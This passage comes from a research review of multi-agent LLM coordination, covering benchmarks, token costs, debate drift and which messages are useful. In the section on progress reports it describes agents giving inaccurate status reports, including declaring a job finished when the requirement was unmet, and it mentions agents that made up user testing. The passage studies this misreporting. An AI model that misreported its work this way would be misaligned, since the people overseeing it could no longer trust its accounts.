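Agents that could only write to each other did about half as well as a single agent, as was also the case with the older models. Without the scratchpad, the team with a leader did almost as badly. A description of code is evidently a poor substitute for the code, and naming a leader doesn't make up for the difference. Destefanis and Aste also found no reliable gain from merely telling one agent in its prompt that it was the coordinator.

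The last row is the most direct test of status updates. The task list itself was valuable, but under the protocol the lead spent turns reminding its teammate to mark items as done. Removing the protocol cut the typical task from 4 minutes 23 seconds to 4 minutes 6 seconds and did not lower success.

Sharing code can also cause agents to lose work. In 32% of the full benchmark's tasks, the two agents sharing through Git copied from each other until they submitted identical work, which usually contained only one of the two features.

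The small differences in the right-hand column could be due to chance. In another set of runs on 50 pairs, CooperBench found that agents sharing code through Git did slightly worse than one agent, 25 to 27, instead of better. A further report from CooperBench (2026) found that, on a second harness, the led team scored 58% and one agent 56%, a gap well within chance. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) measured how large chance differences can be by comparing arrangements while their shared memory was still empty. The arrangements should have worked identically at that point, but their outcomes differed on 26 to 39 of 100 tasks.

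The led team's advantage on the full benchmark, about six points across more than 600 tasks, is harder to attribute to luck. But the team used two agents and still took longer than a single agent, because the lead kept working for about two minutes after its teammate finished. The report has no token counts, so we can't tell how many more tokens the team used to gain those six points.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do give token counts in *Relic*. In 360 runs with three models, they had agents build or repair ten software products and counted how many groups of related tests each result passed in full.

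| Arrangement | Groups of tests passed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8.2% | 3.4 million |
| Eight agents with peer review | 16.0% | 45.2 million |
| Eight agents, harness chooses routine actions | 14.1% | 4.3 million |
| The same, with rules the agents adopt and the harness enforces | 19.8% | 7.3 million |

The ordinary team passed about twice as much as one agent but used 13 times as many tokens. When a scoring formula in the harness chose each agent's next action, without calling the model, the team kept most of that gain and used less than a tenth as many tokens as the ordinary team. Some of the tokens saved were not messages, and the design also changed in other ways. Still, most of what the ordinary team wrote can't have been necessary for its result.

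### When a group is worth its overhead

Whether coordination helps also depends on the task. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of group on six tests, in 260 combinations of model, test and arrangement. Each group had the same total budget as a single agent, so each member had fewer steps, and discussion could use up steps needed for the work. The table shows each group's success relative to a single agent's.

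| Test | Single agent's success | Group without messages | Best group with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Software bugs | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Minecraft planning | 57% | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news, another the company's official filings and a third the reports on its operations. A single agent has to do these in turn, and its analysis tends to be shallow. Most of the gain over a single agent came from dividing the work, since agents that never wrote to each other still did 57% better.

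Crafting a wall in Minecraft has no such parts. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A group assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory. The group's mistake was splitting the job, though the messages that followed were also wasteful.

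In all five tests, the best talking group beat the silent one. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the messages, because the software joined the silent agents' answers together without cross-checking them. But on the sixth test, which involved jobs at a computer's command line, silent groups did 2% better than a single agent, and groups with a coordinator did 19% worse.

On average, groups did almost exactly as well as single agents (−0.3%). Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to do harm once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because there is less room for improvement but the overhead remains. *TeamBench* (2026) also found that teams helped where single agents struggled and hurt where single agents already did well. The 45% threshold is only a rough guide. Kim and colleagues' formula explains just over a third of the variation in results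 not used to fit it, and the GPT-5.5 team with a leader improved on a single agent that already scored 56%.

If the pattern holds, stronger models will have less use for teammates on any given task. Claude Opus 4.7's behavior in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) fits this prediction. As a lead with minimal guidance, it almost never delegated, and its teams scored the same as a single agent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, delegated readily, but its teams did no better than one agent and cost about twice as much.

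Larger groups have more trouble coordinating. On 46 CooperBench tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The drop was smaller in *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning for agents with simulated bodies, from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. Messages generally helped in that test, but agents that decided separately and talked still did worse than a single planner that could see everything.

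### The accuracy of progress reports

A message such as "the parser is nearly finished" helps the agent that reads it only if it is true. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested the accuracy of such reports from agents serving simulated customers of a phone company. The agents had to end each message with a tag showing whether they were still gathering information, ready to act, partly done or finished. The researchers worked out the correct tag from the state of the simulated system.

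GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the correct tag 91–99% of the time before they acted and 87–89% of the time after they finished, but only 6–12% of the time in between. Among the models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong tags were for a stage the task had already passed. The rest marked the task as finished. In one run, the agent declared the job done when the customer's connection had reached only 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200.

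Newer models instead struggle to recognise when a task is finished. GPT-6 Astra identified the current stage correctly every time in mid-task, once the researchers had removed some formatting, but recognised a finished task only 48% of the time. Claude Opus 5 also did well in mid-task and poorly at the end. When these models were wrong about a finished task, they always named an earlier stage.

Most of these errors are outdated reports, unlike the user testing that Ratliff's agents made up. In a group, an outdated report would make colleagues wait for something that already exists or build it again. However, the agents in this study reported to a customer, not to each other. A model may also pick the wrong tag while describing the situation correctly in its own words.

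Many models also reported when they had nothing to report. In a scripted version of the test, Wang and colleagues included moments after the final report when the models should not have reported again. Most did, with error rates of 90–100%. The agent that announced 13 times that it was standing by may have had the same tendency.

### Long debates

Another defence of talk is that discussion improves decisions. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, had three agents discuss a question for seven rounds and vote on an answer after each. They measured the change in quality from one round to the next as

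FOCUS(r) = P(r) − P(r−1)

where P(r) is the score of the group's answer after round r, from 0 to 1. If these changes add up to less than zero over several rounds, the discussion has drifted away from the problem.

On questions with a right answer, the 18 messages that followed the first round of each discussion usually had no effect on the answer. Of 5,486 discussions, 286 improved, 411 got worse, and the other 87% ended where they had started.

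Eight experts then examined 170 excerpts in which the answer had got worse. They found a lack of progress in 35%, poor feedback in 26% and a lack of clarity, which included overanalysis, in 25%. Repeating the same points can't by itself make a correct answer wrong, but agents that had already agreed tended to keep proposing small changes, and some of these made the answer worse. The agents adding to the Global Data Mosaic also kept proposing changes after they had agreed.

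The experiment used Llama 3.1 70B, a weak model by current standards, and showed each agent only the previous round, which would cause repetition in any discussion. An extra message can evidently help if it addresses what has gone wrong. On one set of questions, Becker and colleagues added an agent that gave advice when another model detected drift, and the number of discussions that drifted and never recovered fell from 36 to 25, out of 373.

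### Records that other agents use

Agents in the Village rarely returned to their guides and histories, while in TerraLingua information lasted when agents reworked each other's documents. Neither case shows whether reading a record improves the work. Du and colleagues tested this by taking rules that one group had developed, such as requiring a second agent to review any change to a shared interface, and giving them to new agents working on a different product. The new agents passed 25.4% of the behaviour tests with no rules, 34.6% when they could read the rules, and 41.2% when the harness also enforced them.

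So written records can help agents that had no part in writing them. Unlike the Village's records, these were screened, because agents had to base each proposal on a visible problem and get it approved. In 60 runs, agents proposed 497 rules, of which 280 came into lasting use. The researchers could link only 32 of them both to changes that other agents made and to independently tested results.

A record of everything that happened seems to help much less. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, agents with access to a store of events from their peers' earlier attempts recovered from past failures no better than agents without it, and possibly a little worse. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

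### What useful messages contain

Few exchanges in CooperBench worked, and all that did ended in a commitment specific enough for the partner to plan around. Some pairs agreed on who would build what, and both agents confirmed it. Others divided a file by exact line numbers. In the best negotiations, one agent offered complete alternatives, each stating what both agents would do, so the other only had to pick one.

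Message counts are consistent with this. Khatua and colleagues found an average of 32.6 references to line numbers in runs without conflicts and 22.5 in runs with them. Runs without conflicts also had about two plans for every question, compared with 1.3 in runs with conflicts. The questions aren't necessarily harmful, since agents in trouble have more to ask.

Agents can agree on which lines each will edit without agreeing on what the code should do. In one task, two agents had to add options to the same function in Jinja2, a tool for filling in web page templates. They exchanged ten messages, totaling over 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit lines 1161 to 1230. One agent's option was meant to be off by default, but the two never confirmed this. Each then wrote both options into its own copy of the code, their choices didn't match, and the task failed.

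Destefanis and Aste saw a similar failure when they split an eight-step calculation among eight agents. The agents had to decide whether to round at every step or once at the end. They discussed rounding in all ten runs, never agreed, and failed every time. The question fell between two agents' steps, so neither was responsible for settling it. More discussion would have been worthwhile if it had ended in a decision.

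Some of the overhead comes from how agents send messages. Destefanis and Aste found that the number of messages at first grew almost with the square of the team's size, largely because agents began by introducing themselves to one another. If every agent writes to every other, eight agents send 56 introductions and sixteen send 240. With a shared file or a broadcast, each agent would need to write only one. The largest teams began to broadcast, and the growth levelled off.

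Messages are most likely to be worth sending when they come early and settle something the recipient can't find out alone, such as who will edit a file or what value a shared function should return. Answers to questions that are holding up another agent are also likely to be worth sending. Progress updates seldom are, because agents often get them wrong and a harness can show the same information through test results or the shared code. The exception is an update that changes what another agent should do next, such as a notice that an interface it relies on has changed.
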